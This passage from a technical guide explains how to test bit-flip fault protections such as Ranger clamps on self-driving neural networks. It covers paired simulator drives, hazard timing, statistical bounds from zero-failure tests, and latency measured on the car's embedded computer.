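2. Drive with random faults, once with the protection and once without, keeping the route, traffic, weather and random seed the same.
3. Repeat this with severe faults and report the results separately.
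4. Record how far the output moves, as well as every hazard and accident and when it happens.
5. Measure the running time on the computer that the car will use.

The fault-free drives matter because a car almost never has a fault. Suppose one double flip gets past the memory's error-correcting code every million hours. At LBC's hazard rate of 5.9%, that would cause one hazard every 17 million hours. Even if Ranger prevented all of these hazards, its clipping would cancel the benefit if it caused one extra hazard every 17 million fault-free hours.

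No simulation can cover that many hours, but an engineer can look for clipping directly by running the network with and without the clamps on every frame and letting one version drive. If no clamp changes a value, both versions give the same waypoints, apart from rounding. Any larger difference identifies a clipped frame and shows how much the clipping changed the waypoints. If rain often triggers the clamps, the engineer can record new bounds with rainy drives included. These bounds will be higher and therefore less protective, so the engineer has to repeat the tests with faults.

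Paired drives make an improvement easier to detect because only pairs with different outcomes count. If the protection prevents six hazards and causes none, such a one-sided result would occur by chance 3% of the time. At LBC's hazard rate, about 100 random faults would produce six hazards. But one fault can crash the car on some drives and not on others, as the fault in layer 38 did, so each pair should be repeated with several seeds.

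The engineer should choose the severe faults again after adding the protection, as Gao and colleagues did in their robot tests. LBC's highest-ranked weights are mostly in the early layers, where Ranger worked best in the four-fault study, so a list made for the unprotected network may miss the faults that are most dangerous with protection in place.

Tests should also vary when the fault occurs. Zhao and colleagues found that the same kinds of bit flips caused hazards sooner when they occurred at a risky moment. In Minecraft, errors did little harm while the agent was looking for a tree but often ruined the task once it started chopping.

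### Hazards and the time before them

Hazards and accidents show whether the protection works, while the size of the output error only helps to explain the result. The list of hazards should be broad. Schmedding and colleagues counted leaving the lane and following too closely, but not running a red light, although CARLA can record it.

A protection that only delays a hazard can still be useful if it gives the software time to repair the corrupted weight. LBC's hazards typically began after one or two seconds, while finding and reloading a corrupted weight took up to 0.43 seconds in the earlier checksum example.

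The average time to a hazard can mislead because it includes only the drives that had one. If a protection prevents all the late hazards and none of the early ones, the average falls even though the car is safer. A better measure is the share of all drives that have had a hazard after one second, two seconds, five seconds and so on.

### What zero failures prove

If a protection fails on a share p of faults, the chance of seeing no failures in n randomly chosen faults is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

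p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large n

| Faults tested, no failures | The true failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to LBC's trunk, where Ranger removed all accidents for both faults tested. Even if those two were a random sample, Ranger could still fail on three quarters of such faults. More drives with the same two corrupted networks wouldn't help, because they would still test only two faults.

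The number of faults to test depends on how often faults occur. If a car had 1,000 FIT of uncorrected weight faults and the whole ASIL D target of 10 FIT were allotted to them, at most 1% could be dangerous. To show this, an engineer would need to test 300 random faults without a failure, which would take five hours at one fault per one-minute drive. If any drive failed, the engineer would need a larger sample.

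Small samples can also make chance differences look like real effects. Gao and colleagues tested an unprotected robot arm trying to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with its normal weights and in 16 of 20 after 100 random changes to the weights. The 95% intervals, 46% to 88% and 56% to 94%, overlap widely, so there is no reason to think the changes helped. After 100 selected changes the arm never succeeded, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

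Xie and colleagues show how a measured success rate stabilizes with more attempts. In one test, their agent's success rate was 85% after 20 attempts, 92.5% after 80 and 89.5% after 200. They give a margin of error of 3 to 5 percentage points for 100 attempts, but at a success rate of 90% it is closer to 6.

### Running time on the car's computer

A simulator can pause the simulated driving until the network has finished its calculation, so even a very slow protection method may appear to have no effect on the driving. Yuan and Kurdahi avoid this by running their driving software on a separate embedded computer, an Nvidia Jetson. This set-up includes delays that a simulation alone can miss, such as those caused by several programs competing for the processor.

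They also measured the effect of missing camera frames, which gives an idea of the harm that late frames could do. The table shows the share of successful drives. PilotNet is a steering network of the same kind as Dave, and the modular system has separate perception, planning and control programs.

| System and task | 1% of frames lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |
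| Modular, following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| PilotNet, following a lane | 100% | 100% | 94.2% | 90.3% |
| PilotNet, sharp turn | 98.4% | 98.4% | 92.6% | 84.6% |

If a protection made 5% of frames too late to use, the modular system could fail about a quarter of its overtaking attempts even with no flipped bits. The average running time wouldn't show these late frames, so the engineer should also record the slowest frames and count how many miss the deadline.
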